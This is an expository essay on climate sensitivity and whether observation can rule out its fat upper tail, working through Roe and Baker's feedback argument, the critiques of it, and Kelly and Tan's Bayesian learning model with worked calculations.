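# How fast observation can rule out the fat upper tail of climate sensitivity

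## What is climate sensitivity, and what is a fat upper tail?

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and that range barely changed for more than thirty years. Much of the worry about climate change concerns the fat upper tail, the values above this range that are improbable but hard to dismiss. Roe and Baker argued in 2007 that this tail would be hard to narrow, while Kelly and Tan calculated in 2015 that a few decades of temperature readings could rule it out. The dispute is about whether observation can rule out the high values before anyone knows the central one.

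Climate sensitivity is short for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines it as the steady-state change in surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide from pre-industrial conditions. Reaching a steady state takes centuries. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 report, excludes the slow response of the ice sheets from ECS because it may continue for several millennia. The transient climate response (TCR) is a shorter-run measure. It is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. TCR is lower than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat in year 70.

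### Forcing and feedback

Extra carbon dioxide upsets the balance between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. Radiative forcing is the size of this imbalance, in watts per square metre. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the 1979 assessment by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, used a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues put it at 3.93, give or take 0.47, so the estimate has barely changed in four decades of research.

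If nothing changed except temperature, 4 watts of forcing would warm the surface by about 1°C. But warming alters other things that in turn affect temperature, and these loops, called climate feedbacks, are harder to work out. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and Charney's 1979 panel estimated that this roughly doubles the warming, to 2°C. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Low clouds mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones probably warm it by trapping heat. The panel thought clouds were one of the weakest parts of the models, and they remain the largest source of uncertainty about feedbacks. Researchers often express the total feedback as a factor f, the share of the warming response that returns as further warming. ECS is proportional to 1/(1 − f), a relation central to Roe and Baker's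 argument.

### The range of 1979

The panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole. It had results from five runs of three-dimensional climate models, three by Syukuro Manabe's group and two by James Hansen's, with average warmings between about 2 and 3.9°C. The panel judged from each model's physical shortcomings that Manabe's runs underestimated the warming and Hansen's overestimated it. It took 2°C from Manabe's runs as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs as an upper bound. To allow for error, it then subtracted 0.5°C from the lower bound and added 1°C to the upper, where the margin was larger because nobody knew what high clouds would do. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. The panel described the bounds taken from the models as informed guesses at best.

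They attached no probability to the range. The IPCC later called it "likely", which in its vocabulary means a chance of at least 66%. *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018) traces the same 1.5 to 4.5°C range through the IPCC reports of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, except in 2007, when the lower end rose to 2°C. The IPCC narrowed the range in 2021. A 66% range can leave as much as a third of the probability outside it, and it doesn't show how far the part above 4.5°C extends.

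### Fat tails, tail mass and variance

A probability density function is a curve over the possible values of ECS. The area under the curve across any range of values is the probability that the true value lies in that range. The upper tail is the part of the curve far to the right of the middle, where ECS is high. It is fat if the density falls more slowly than an exponential as ECS increases.

Suppose that the density at 10°C is an eighth of the density at 5°C. An exponential curve falls by the same proportion with every further 5 degrees, so at 20°C it is a sixty-fourth of its value at 10°C. A curve that falls with the cube of the temperature falls by the same proportion with every doubling, so at 20°C it is still an eighth of its value at 10°C. The two curves look alike near the middle of the range but differ widely at high temperatures. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly,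 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, reports that an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13% under a normal distribution, the thin-tailed bell curve, and 1.5% under a Pareto distribution whose tail probability falls with the cube of the value.

Definitions of "fat" vary, which causes some confusion. Conte and Kelly reserve the word for tails that decline like a power of the value, and call a tail "heavy" if it falls faster than that but slower than an exponential. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail in their sense and a fat tail under the broader definition above.

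Fatness describes the shape of the tail. It is easily confused with tail mass, the total probability above a given threshold, or with variance, the spread of the whole distribution. Two distributions can rank differently on these three measures. Wagner and Zeckhauser illustrate the IPCC's range with a log-normal distribution that puts 11% of the probability below 1.5°C and 11% above 4.5°C. This can be compared with a normal distribution centred on 3°C, with Charney's margin of 1.5°C read as one standard deviation. The remaining figures are calculated from these two distributions.

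| | Normal distribution | Log-normal distribution of Wagner and Zeckhauser |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of upper tail | thin | fat |
| Standard deviation | 1.5°C | about 1.35°C |
| Probability above 4.5°C | 15.9% | 11% |
| Probability above 6°C | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Probability above 10°C | 0.00015% | 0.13% |

The thin-tailed curve has the larger variance and more mass above 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve overtakes it somewhere below 6°C, and at 10°C gives more than 800 times the probability. A high 95th percentile for ECS therefore does not prove that the tail is fat because, as Conte and Kelly point out, a thin-tailed distribution with a large variance can also produce one. They knew of no study that had tested whether the published estimates have fat or thin tails.

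Ruling out the fat tail can mean showing that the distribution doesn't have one, or showing that little probability lies above some threshold. Strictly speaking, any distribution with an upper limit has no fat tail, even if the limit is 20°C and a tenth of the probability lies above 6°C. New evidence could also cut the probability above 6°C from 3% to 0.1% but leave the rest of the tail declining just as slowly. The tail would still be fat, even though observation had excluded values above 6°C with 99% confidence. A claim of this second kind is about tail mass, and it can be checked only if it gives a threshold and a confidence level.

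High values strongly affect cost estimates because damage rises ever faster with temperature. In Wagner and Zeckhauser's example, an even chance of 2°C or 4°C of warming is far worse than a certain 3°C. Far out in the tail, the expected cost depends on whether damages grow faster than probabilities shrink. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes this relationship, which underlies Weitzman's much-debated "dismal theorem".

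### What a warming record can reveal

Nobody can double the carbon dioxide and wait several centuries. What scientists have is a record of warming so far, and they need some physics to get from there to ECS. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, use a one-line energy balance to show the connection:

C dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the warming since pre-industrial times, F is the radiative forcing, and C is the heat capacity of the climate system, nearly all of it in the ocean. The feedback parameter λ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The left side is the rate at which the system stores heat, and the right side is the energy imbalance that supplies it. Once the ocean has stopped warming, the left side is zero and T = F/λ. For doubled carbon dioxide, this final warming is the ECS, which is roughly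 4/λ, so a small λ means a high sensitivity.

The temperature record contains information about ECS because λ appears in the equation that governs it, but λ has only a faint effect on it while the ocean is still warming. Suppose two planets, one with an ECS of 3°C and the other of 6°C, each have the heat capacity of a layer of water somewhat over 200 metres deep, and a constant forcing of 4 watts per square metre begins on both at the same time. After ten years the first has warmed by 1.08°C and the second by 1.20°C, a difference that natural variability could hide. After fifty years they have warmed by 2.7°C and 4.0°C. Both planets initially warm at the rate F/C, which does not depend on λ. The value of λ begins to matter only when T is large enough for λT to offset a good part of the forcing. This takes a time of the order of C/λ, which is twice as long on the more sensitive planet.

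Charney and colleagues estimated that the ocean would delay equilibrium by decades, and warned that there might be no perceptible signal until considerable climate change was already inevitable.

On the real Earth the same equation gives a rough estimate. Forster and colleagues put human forcing from 1750 to 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre and the resulting warming at 1.29°C, with 0.79 watts still going into storage in the years 2006 to 2018. Then λ is (2.72 − 0.79)/1.29, or about 1.5, and ECS is 3.93/1.5, about 2.6°C. Forget the storage term, as if the ocean had already caught up, and the answer drops to 1.9°C. (This is an illustration rather than an independent measurement, since the figure of 1.29°C comes from a calculation that already uses the IPCC's assessment of ECS.)

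The forcing is the larger source of uncertainty. Its very likely range is 1.96 to 3.48 W/m², and the calculation gives an ECS of 4.3°C at the low end of that range and 1.9°C at the high end. Most of that spread comes from aerosols, fine particles from burning fuel and other sources, which on balance cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. They offset between 0.4 and 1.7 W/m² of greenhouse forcing in 2019. The warming so far is therefore consistent with either high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling or low sensitivity and weak aerosol cooling.

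More accurate thermometers would therefore help very little. Sherwood and Forest judge that the errors in measured warming and in the present energy imbalance are already much smaller than the uncertainty about forcing and how feedbacks behave. λ also varies with where the sea surface warms (the pattern effect), and it may shrink as the ocean approaches equilibrium. For this reason, Forster and colleagues concluded that the warming record gives a firm lower bound on ECS but cannot give an upper bound on its own.

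### Learning by Bayes' rule

Since no single reading settles the value of ECS, what researchers can do is shift probability between the candidates. Bayes' rule fixes the size of the shift. The probabilities held before an observation are the prior, and those held after it are the posterior. For any two candidates,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is under one candidate divided by how probable it is under the other.

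Suppose an observer assigns a 45% probability to an ECS of 2.5°C, 45% to 3.5°C, and 10% to 6°C. A temperature reading then falls midway between the readings expected for the two lower values. If such a reading has a 60% chance of occurring under either of them and a 15% chance under 6°C, the likelihood ratio between 3.5°C and 6°C is 4. The odds against 6°C relative to 3.5°C therefore rise from 4.5:1 to 18:1, and the posterior probability of 6°C is 2.7%. A second, independent reading of the same kind lowers it to 0.7%. The likelihood ratio between 2.5°C and 3.5°C is 1 for both readings, so they don't help the observer decide between those two values.

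That is tail learning, which means rejecting very high values with high confidence while the exact value stays uncertain. It happens here because the reading is much less likely under 6°C than under the other two values, and equally likely under those two. These likelihoods come from a model of what each ECS would have produced, including the forcing. If strong aerosol cooling might have masked the warming of a sensitive planet, the reading becomes more likely under 6°C. Raising that likelihood from 15% to 45% makes the posterior probability of 6°C after one reading 7.7%, not much below the original 10%. Sherwood and Forest find that many ECS studies account for errors in their data but take one plausible model for granted, which makes their distributions too narrow.

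## Why did Roe and Baker expect the upper tail to persist?

The 1979 range survived three decades in which computing power, observations and the number of climate scientists all grew enormously. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) attribute this to the way feedbacks work. Small, symmetrical errors in what scientists know about feedbacks become large, lopsided errors in ECS, and they thought foreseeable research would do little to change that. *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, traces the underlying idea to work by Hansen in 1984 and Schlesinger in 1988, but calls Roe and Baker's version probably the most succinct and accessible.

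### From feedbacks to warming

Without feedbacks, climate models warm by about 0.3°C for each watt per square metre of forcing, or roughly 1.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Roe and Baker write this no-feedback warming as ΔT0. The total warming ΔT is this plus the share f that feedbacks return, so

ΔT = ΔT0 + fΔT, and therefore ΔT = ΔT0/(1 − f).

In *This Climate Goes to Eleven*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) explains the same result as a series. The first 1.2°C of warming leads to a further 1.2f °C, which leads to 1.2f² °C, and so on. As long as f is below 1, the terms add up to 1.2/(1 − f) °C. If f is 1 or more, each round of warming is at least as large as the one before, and the sum grows without limit.

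An ECS of 2°C corresponds to an f of 0.4, and 4.5°C to an f of 0.73. The same increase in f raises ECS far more when f is already high. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises ECS from 2.0 to 2.4°C, while going from 0.75 to 0.85 raises it from 4.8 to 8.0°C.

For small errors, the slope of the curve gives the rate of exchange. Roe and Baker define the gain G as ΔT/ΔT0, which equals 1/(1 − f). Its slope is 1/(1 − f)², or G². If f has a standard deviation of σf, the uncertainty in the gain is therefore

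δG ≈ G²σf.

At a gain of 3, or an ECS of 3.6°C, an error in f produces an error nine times as large in the gain. A σf of 0.13 becomes an error of about 1.2 in the gain, or 1.4°C in ECS.

Roe and Baker took their values of σf from two comparisons of climate models, one by Colman and one by Soden and Held. In Colman's set, water vapour (combined with changes in how temperature falls with height) contributed an average of 0.42 to f, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Clouds contributed 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and snow and ice contributed 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Clouds contributed most of the uncertainty. Together, the three give a mean f of 0.70 and a σf of 0.14. Soden and Held's models give 0.62 and 0.13.

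### The skewed distribution

Suppose that f follows a normal distribution with mean f̄ and standard deviation σf. Every value of f below 1 corresponds to one value of ΔT, so the probability in a thin slice of f must equal the probability in the matching slice of ΔT. The slices differ in width. Since f = 1 − ΔT0/ΔT, a small change in ΔT corresponds to a change in f that is ΔT0/ΔT² times as large. This factor is 0.3 at 2°C and only 0.012 at 10°C. Multiplying the density of f by it gives the density of ΔT, which is Roe and Baker's Equation 3:

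h(ΔT) = [1/(σf√(2π))] × (ΔT0/ΔT²) × exp{−½[(1 − f̄ − ΔT0/ΔT)/σf]²}

If f̄ is 0.65 and σf is 0.13, a feedback factor one standard deviation below the mean gives a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, and one standard deviation above gives 5.5°C. At two standard deviations, the values are 2.0°C and 13.3°C. The errors in f are symmetrical, so all of the skew comes from dividing by 1 − f.

To test the formula, Roe and Baker compared it with the results of climateprediction.net, a project that had run thousands of variants of one climate model. The curves calculated from Colman's and from Soden and Held's feedbacks were close to the project's distribution, and a fit with f̄ = 0.67 and σf = 0.12 was closer. Roe and Baker also fitted the formula to published distributions from six other studies, which had used widely varying methods. These fits were mostly good, with some differences in the tails. The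 fitted values ranged from 0.15 to 0.86 for f̄ and from 0.10 to 0.35 for σf.

Those later fits are weaker evidence than they look, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit most curves with one peak and a long right tail. The comparison with climateprediction.net is more persuasive because the feedback values came from other models, though it still compares models with models. Even so, the formula conveniently summarized what the field believed in 2007, and Kelly and Tan later used the same distribution as their prior.

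### What a smaller σf changes

Roe and Baker argued that reducing σf steadily lowers the probability of very large warming, for example above 8°C, but barely changes the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the IPCC's range. They therefore concluded that foreseeable improvements in understanding would not greatly narrow the range of ECS.

I calculated the following figures from the formula, using f̄ = 0.65 and ΔT0 = 1.2°C. They do not appear in Roe and Baker's paper.

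| σf | Below 4.5°C | 4.5 to 8°C | Above 8°C | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 2.5 to 5.6°C |
| 0.13 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 2.7 to 4.6°C |
| 0.10 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 2.9 to 4.2°C |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.003% | 3.1 to 3.8°C |

(The column for warming above 8°C includes the cases where f is 1 or more. They account for 4 of the 16 percentage points in the first row and very little in the others.)

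Halving σf from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the probability of a sensitivity above 8°C by about 14 percentage points and raises the probability of one below 4.5°C by about the same amount, so the probability between 4.5°C and 8°C stays about the same. Halving σf again, to 0.05, removes most of the probability from that middle range, because hardly any is left above 8°C to replace what moves below 4.5°C.

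The band holds the most probability when σf is about 0.14, almost exactly the value Roe and Baker's two sets of models give. Small changes in σf near this maximum barely change the probability, so Roe and Baker were right that a modest improvement on the knowledge of 2007 would make little difference. But reducing σf to 0.05 would cut the probability in the band to a quarter of its maximum, and nothing in the formula prevents σf from falling that far.

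Roe and Baker sometimes word their claim too broadly. In the abstract, they describe the probability of large temperature increases as relatively insensitive to reduced uncertainty, and a figure caption extends this to warming above about 10°C. But by their own formula, the probability of warming above about 10°C falls from 12.5% to 1.1% as σf goes from 0.20 to 0.10. Shalizi found a similar effect in a simulation that drew 10,000 values of f around a mean of 0.6. When he cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05, the extreme cases disappeared and the largest gain fell from almost 26 to about 5. He still thought the narrowing disappointingly slow, since the outcome could be twice the typical one.

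They also say the band is insensitive to f̄, but this claim is less accurate. With σf at 0.20, lowering f̄ from 0.75 to 0.55 cuts the band from 22% to 11%. Evidence would usually shift the mean as well as shrink the spread, so a calculation that holds f̄ at 0.65 leaves out part of what an observer could learn.

Roe and Baker ended by predicting that the range in the next IPCC report would not differ greatly from that of 2007. They were right, as the 2013 report went back to Charney's range. But this doesn't show that they had found the reason, and the climate scientist James Annan (2007) had suggested others in the blog post *Roe and Baker*. He argued that researchers had been using a poor prior and looking at one small subset of the data at a time, and that they may have been reluctant to abandon a familiar range.

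Myles Allen and David Frame accepted the pessimism and argued in *Call Off the Quest*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, that the search for an upper bound on ECS should stop. According to RealClimate, they preferred carbon dioxide targets that governments could tighten if warming turned out worse than expected. The bloggers agreed that policy should adapt but doubted that governments would react in time. Annan accused Allen and Frame of declaring the question uninteresting after failing to answer it. The view that high values were hard to rule out was common at the time. In their 2008 review, *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, Knutti and Hegerl also described "fundamental difficulties in ruling out higher values", which they attributed to the physics of the response and to uncertain forcing.

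### Values of f near 1

A normal distribution has no upper limit, so it always gives some probability to an f of 1 or more. Annan, repeating a complaint from another blog, saw no theoretical or practical basis for a normal distribution cut off at 1. This choice of distribution determines the far end of the tail. The density of f is nearly constant just below 1, so the factor ΔT0/ΔT² makes the density of ΔT fall nearly in proportion to 1/ΔT². Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) point out in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* that such a distribution has no finite mean or variance.

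The tail is fat even by Conte and Kelly's strict definition, but it shouldn't be taken literally. With f̄ = 0.65 and σf = 0.13, the formula gives a probability of about 0.1% to an ECS above 100°C. No evidence supports that figure, which comes from assuming a bell curve for f that extends to f = 1 and cutting it off there.

Roe and Baker anticipated this objection in the supplement to their paper. They removed every value of f that would give more than 8°C and rescaled the rest, and the probability of warming above 5°C then became almost independent of σf. Doing the same to the example above leaves a 21% probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C when σf is 0.20 or 0.13, 18% when it is 0.10 and 5% when it is 0.05. So the result for this band does not depend on the extreme tail. But a distribution that stops at 8°C has no fat tail in the strict sense, and their argument gives no independent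 reason to believe in one. It supports only a substantial probability of moderately high values, as long as σf stays above about 0.1.

### The choice of measure

Hannart and colleagues accepted the error magnification and the band probabilities. Their own calculation gave probabilities between 18 and 20% for σf from 0.10 to 0.20. But they objected to using a band to measure uncertainty. Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty in f by its standard deviation, but uncertainty in ECS by the probability that it fell between two fixed temperatures.

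For any quantity, the probability of falling in a fixed interval a little above the centre of a distribution depends on the spread in the same way. When the spread is tiny, that probability is close to zero. As the spread grows, the probability rises to a maximum, then falls as more of the distribution lies far outside the interval. Near the maximum, changing the spread barely changes the probability. Hannart and colleagues therefore called the insensitivity a mathematical artefact.

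An ordinary measure of spread gives quite a different result. For a mean f near 0.65, they found that the spread of ECS is about 9.8 times the spread of f, so halving one roughly halves the other. The last column of the table shows that the middle half of the distribution is 1.4°C wide at a σf of 0.10 and 0.7°C wide at 0.05. At larger spreads, ECS narrows even faster than f does. The magnification that Roe and Baker identified also applies when the spread of f shrinks, so a small gain in knowledge about f should bring a large gain in knowledge about ECS.

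Roe and Kyle Armour returned to the question in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (2011). They agreed that the range narrows by any measure, but replied that the probability above 4.5°C is "stubbornly persistent". They explained that the peak of the distribution moves to higher temperatures as σf shrinks, which partly offsets the narrowing. They also measured how lopsided the distribution is by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. This ratio was 4.0 for their distribution, compared with 1 for a symmetrical one. Lowering it to 2 would require σf to fall from 0.13 to 0.07, and lowering it to 1 would require σf to fall about ten-thousandfold.

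The last figure has little bearing on whether observation can exclude high values, because a distribution can stay lopsided while its whole upper side shrinks toward zero. In the table, the probability above 4.5°C falls slowly at first, from 34% to 26% and then 20%, before dropping to 5%. Hannart and colleagues were right about the breadth of the distribution, and Roe and Baker were right about the band within a certain range of σf. The abstract of the 2007 paper did not separate the two claims.

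### Nonlinear feedbacks

So far f has been a constant. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, attacked this assumption. The formula ΔT0/(1 − f) comes from treating the planet's radiation as a straight-line function of temperature and ignoring higher-order terms. That is reasonable when 1 − f is comfortably large. As f approaches 1, the linear term shrinks towards zero and the neglected terms are the only ones left to restore the balance. Keeping the next term gives

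(1 − f)ΔT/0.3 + a(ΔT)² = ΔR,

where ΔR is the forcing and a measures how strongly the extra loss of heat grows with the square of the warming. At f = 1 the first term vanishes and ΔT equals √(ΔR/a), which is finite. The infinite warming disappears and, if a is large enough, so does most of the skew.

Roe and Baker had considered nonlinear effects in their supplement and found them tiny, but Zaliapin and Ghil showed that the calculation replaced the squared term with a linear one, which brought the infinity back. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, called this point trivially correct but questioned the size of *a*. They collected twelve values from published model studies, and all lay between about −0.06 and 0.06, whereas Zaliapin and Ghil had illustrated their argument with values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Four of the twelve were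 negative, and in those cases the nonlinearity made the skew worse.

Values of 1 and 10 for a can't describe the Earth. With a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, even an f of 1 would give only 1.9°C of warming if a were 1, and 0.6°C if a were 10, which is half the warming without any feedbacks. An a of 0.1 is harder to dismiss. Roe and Baker wrote that a would have to be almost ten times the published values to make a significant difference. But Roe and Armour solved the full quadratic equation and found that an a of 0.11, less than twice the largest published value, would halve their measure of skew and eliminate the tail above 8°C. Even an a of 0.06 lowers the skew from 4.0 to 2.8.

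In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) insisted that reliable prediction needs both linear and nonlinear methods. Annan (2010), in *another look at climate sensitivity*, called their original point elegant but was unsure how much it matters, since ECS can still be high if the nonlinearity is small. Annan seems right for values between 4.5 and 8°C. Above that, the linear formula is least reliable, and stronger nonlinearity could remove much of the probability the formula gives to extreme warming.

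### How far σf can fall

None of this determines how small σf can become. Roe and Baker say that σf can represent imperfect understanding of the physics, imperfect observations, and real variability in the strength of the feedbacks. Research can reduce the first two, but the third, if large, would limit how far σf could fall. They also suggest that several nonlinear interactions might together add about 0.1 to σf and would be enormously harder to constrain than the linear feedbacks, so there may be a practical limit to how well ECS can be predicted. They offer this as a possibility and do not derive it.

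Annan rejected the idea that ECS is inherently uncertain. He proposed a thought experiment in which we double carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level, hold it there for 200 years, and measure the average temperature over 30 years. He argued that repeating this in a climate model from different starting conditions would give answers within about 0.1°C of each other, so chaos contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty. On this view, ECS is a number that people don't yet know, and σf has no obvious lower limit.

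Even the value of σf at the time was disputed. Hannart and colleagues put it at about 0.09, low enough for further progress to begin emptying the band, while Roe and Baker used 0.13 or 0.14. *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity* (Huybers, 2010) helps explain the gap. In 12 climate model runs, Huybers found that stronger cloud feedback tended to go with weaker feedbacks from snow and ice and from water vapour. The models' 95% interval for ECS was 2.1 to 5.5°C, and it widened to 1.9 to 8.0°C when he removed this compensation. These intervals correspond to a σf of about 0.09 and 0.12. The smaller figure is better if the compensation is a property of the real climate, but too optimistic if it arises because modellers adjust their models to match the present climate.

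Better knowledge of clouds would reduce σf, but the size of the reduction depends on which set of models is used. If errors in the different feedbacks are independent, removing all the uncertainty about clouds would lower σf from 0.14 to 0.085 in Colman's set and from 0.13 to 0.045 in Soden and Held's.

Another way to reduce σf is to combine separate lines of evidence. If each estimate of f is independent and has a σf of 0.13, combining two reduces σf to 0.09, and combining four reduces it to 0.065, which leaves about 10% in the band. Annan and Hargreaves, in a study cited by RealClimate, combined twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age and found a high probability that ECS was below 4.5°C. Roe and Armour agreed that substantial progress on the tail would probably have to come from combining estimates, or from looking at patterns in space and time as well as global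 averages, but they warned that showing the estimates are independent is very hard.

Roe and Armour also applied the argument directly to the temperature record. They used a warming of 0.76 ± 0.11°C and a net forcing, after subtracting the heat going into the ocean, of 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. ECS is proportional to the warming divided by the net forcing, so the more uncertain quantity is again in the denominator. The resulting distribution is even more lopsided, with a median of 3.0°C and a 95th percentile of 12.1°C. The very high values come from the possibility that a very small net forcing produced the observed warming.

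The feedback factor f equals 1 − 0.3F/T, where F is the net forcing and T the warming. With 0.76°C of warming, an error of 0.55 in F therefore causes an error of 0.3 × 0.55/0.76, or about 0.22, in f. At the 1.29°C that Forster and colleagues gave for 2019, the same error in F would give a σf of only 0.13. Because the error in F is divided by T, continued warming can reduce σf even if knowledge of the forcing never improves. This assumes that the feedbacks behind past warming will also govern future warming, which the pattern effect puts in doubt. The highest sensitivities also take the longest to become apparent, as Baker and Roe argued in 2009.

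## How did Kelly and Tan exclude the tail within decades?

Roe and Baker showed how the range of ECS depends on σf, but not how quickly σf would fall as new observations came in. The economists David Kelly and Zhuo Tan worked this out in *Learning and climate feedbacks* (2015). They gave an imaginary planner a prior taken from Roe and Baker and had the planner update it every year from the latest global temperature. They found that learning the exact ECS takes a long time, but that the probability in the upper tail shrinks quickly, because an ordinary temperature reading is evidence against the extremes.

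The detailed figures come from Kelly and Tan's 2013 working paper, *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, an earlier version of the same study. Its abstract reports the same findings as the later one but calls tail learning "partial learning". The working paper's text and tables sometimes disagree. For example, the expected time for the stricter of two tail tests is 17 years in the text and 14.58 years in the table. Where they differ, this section uses the figures from the tables.

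### A one-line climate

The planner's model of the climate is a single equation for the warming T since pre-industrial times:

T(t) = β1·T(t−1) + β2·log2(M/MB) + ν(t)

M is the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere and MB is the pre-industrial amount, so the logarithm counts doublings. β2 is the warming that one doubling adds in a single year, which Kelly and Tan set at 0.966°C. β1 is the share of last year's warming that carries over into this year. The last term, ν, is a random weather shock drawn each year from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.11°C.

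If the concentration doubles and stays doubled, the logarithm equals 1, and temperature stops changing when T = β1·T + β2. Therefore

ECS = β2/(1 − β1).

A β1 of 0.65 gives an ECS of 2.76°C, while 0.77 gives 4.26°C, 0.81 gives 5°C and 0.90 gives 10°C. This is the same curve as Roe and Baker's, with β1 in place of f, so a symmetrical uncertainty about β1 again becomes a lopsided uncertainty about ECS.

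Kelly and Tan also used Roe and Baker's mean of 0.65 and standard deviation of 0.13. But the numerator in their formula is 0.966°C, compared with 1.2°C in Roe and Baker's, so the same mean and standard deviation give lower sensitivities. The planner therefore has a smaller tail to remove, starting with a probability of about 15% that ECS exceeds 4.5°C, compared with 26% in Roe and Baker's formula.

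The planner knows the forcing, the heat capacity of the ocean, the typical size of the weather shocks and everything else in the equation except β1. The simulations begin in 2005, with 0.731°C of warming and a greenhouse gas concentration 36% above the pre-industrial level.

### How the planner updates

Each year the planner takes the new temperature and subtracts the part that comes from greenhouse gases, which the model treats as known. What remains is

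H(t+1) = T(t+1) − β2·log2(M/MB) = β1·T(t) + ν(t+1),

where M is the new year's concentration. This is a regression with one unknown slope. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, use a later version of the model and explain it this way: after an unusually warm year, the planner has to judge whether the feedbacks are stronger than expected or the weather happened to be warm.

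Because both the prior and the weather are normally distributed, the posterior is normal too, and Bayes' rule reduces to two formulas. Let μ be the planner's mean estimate of β1, S the variance of that estimate, and p the precision of the weather, 1/0.11², or about 83. Then

μ(t+1) = [μ(t) + S(t)·p·T(t)·H(t+1)] / [1 + S(t)·p·T(t)²]

S(t+1) = S(t) / [1 + S(t)·p·T(t)²]

In 2005, S is 0.13², or 0.0169, and T is 0.731, so S·p·T² is 0.75. The first reading therefore divides S by 1.75, which lowers the standard deviation of β1 from 0.13 to 0.098. If concentrations stay constant and β1 is 0.65, the model predicts 0.90°C of warming for 2006. A reading of 0.90°C leaves the mean of β1 at 0.65, but a reading of 1.01°C, one standard deviation warmer, raises it to 0.714 and the corresponding ECS from 2.76 to 3.4°C. A single warm year can change the estimate substantially at the start, but the effect fades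 as S shrinks and each new reading gets less weight.

Because H does not appear in the formula for S, a surprising temperature narrows the planner's uncertainty about β1 exactly as much as an expected one. The formula does include T², so the planner learns faster on a warmer planet, where a given difference in β1 has a larger effect on the next year's temperature. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues found that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, in any realistic amount, would slow learning about ECS because it moves the temperature change closer to zero, where it is hard to distinguish from the weather. Cutting emissions slows learning for the same reason, but much less.

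However, a smaller S does not guarantee a narrower range for ECS, because Roe and Baker's magnification still makes high sensitivities much harder to constrain than moderate ones. If the standard deviation of β1 has fallen to 0.03, the values within two standard deviations of the mean correspond to an ECS between 2.4 and 3.3°C when the mean is 0.65, but between 3.8 and 7.3°C when it is 0.807.

### Five years, worked by hand

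Suppose one possible world has an ECS of 2.76°C and another has an ECS of 4.26°C. Both start at 0.731°C in 2005, with constant greenhouse gas concentrations and no weather shocks. Each year's temperature is β1 times the previous year's, plus 0.425°C from the greenhouse gases already in the air.

| Year | ECS 2.76°C (β1 = 0.650) | ECS 4.26°C (β1 = 0.773) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.73°C | 0.73°C | 0 |
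| 2006 | 0.90°C | 0.99°C | 0.09°C |
| 2007 | 1.01°C | 1.19°C | 0.18°C |
| 2008 | 1.08°C | 1.34°C | 0.26°C |
| 2009 | 1.13°C | 1.46°C | 0.34°C |
| 2010 | 1.16°C | 1.56°C | 0.40°C |

After one year the difference is smaller than a typical weather shock. After five it is 0.40°C, between three and four times the standard deviation of one year's weather. (Shocks partly carry over from year to year, so the random error in the 2010 temperature is somewhat larger, about 0.14 to 0.17°C.)

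The planner uses every reading to compare the two worlds, rather than waiting until 2010. If the temperatures follow the 2.76°C column exactly, the five readings together are about 20 times as probable under an ECS of 2.76°C as under 4.26°C. After ten such years the likelihood ratio is about 1,700. The ratio grows even faster against higher values, and between 2.76 and 10°C it is above 300,000 after five years. In general, the logarithm of the ratio grows with the square of the distance between the two values of β1, so distant values can be ruled out long before close ones.

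The two formulas give the probability of the whole tail. The tail begins at 4.26°C, which corresponds to a β1 of 0.773. At the start, this border is 0.95 standard deviations above the planner's mean estimate of β1, so about 17% of the probability lies beyond it. Five readings shrink the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.047, which puts the same border 2.6 standard deviations away and leaves only 0.4% beyond it.

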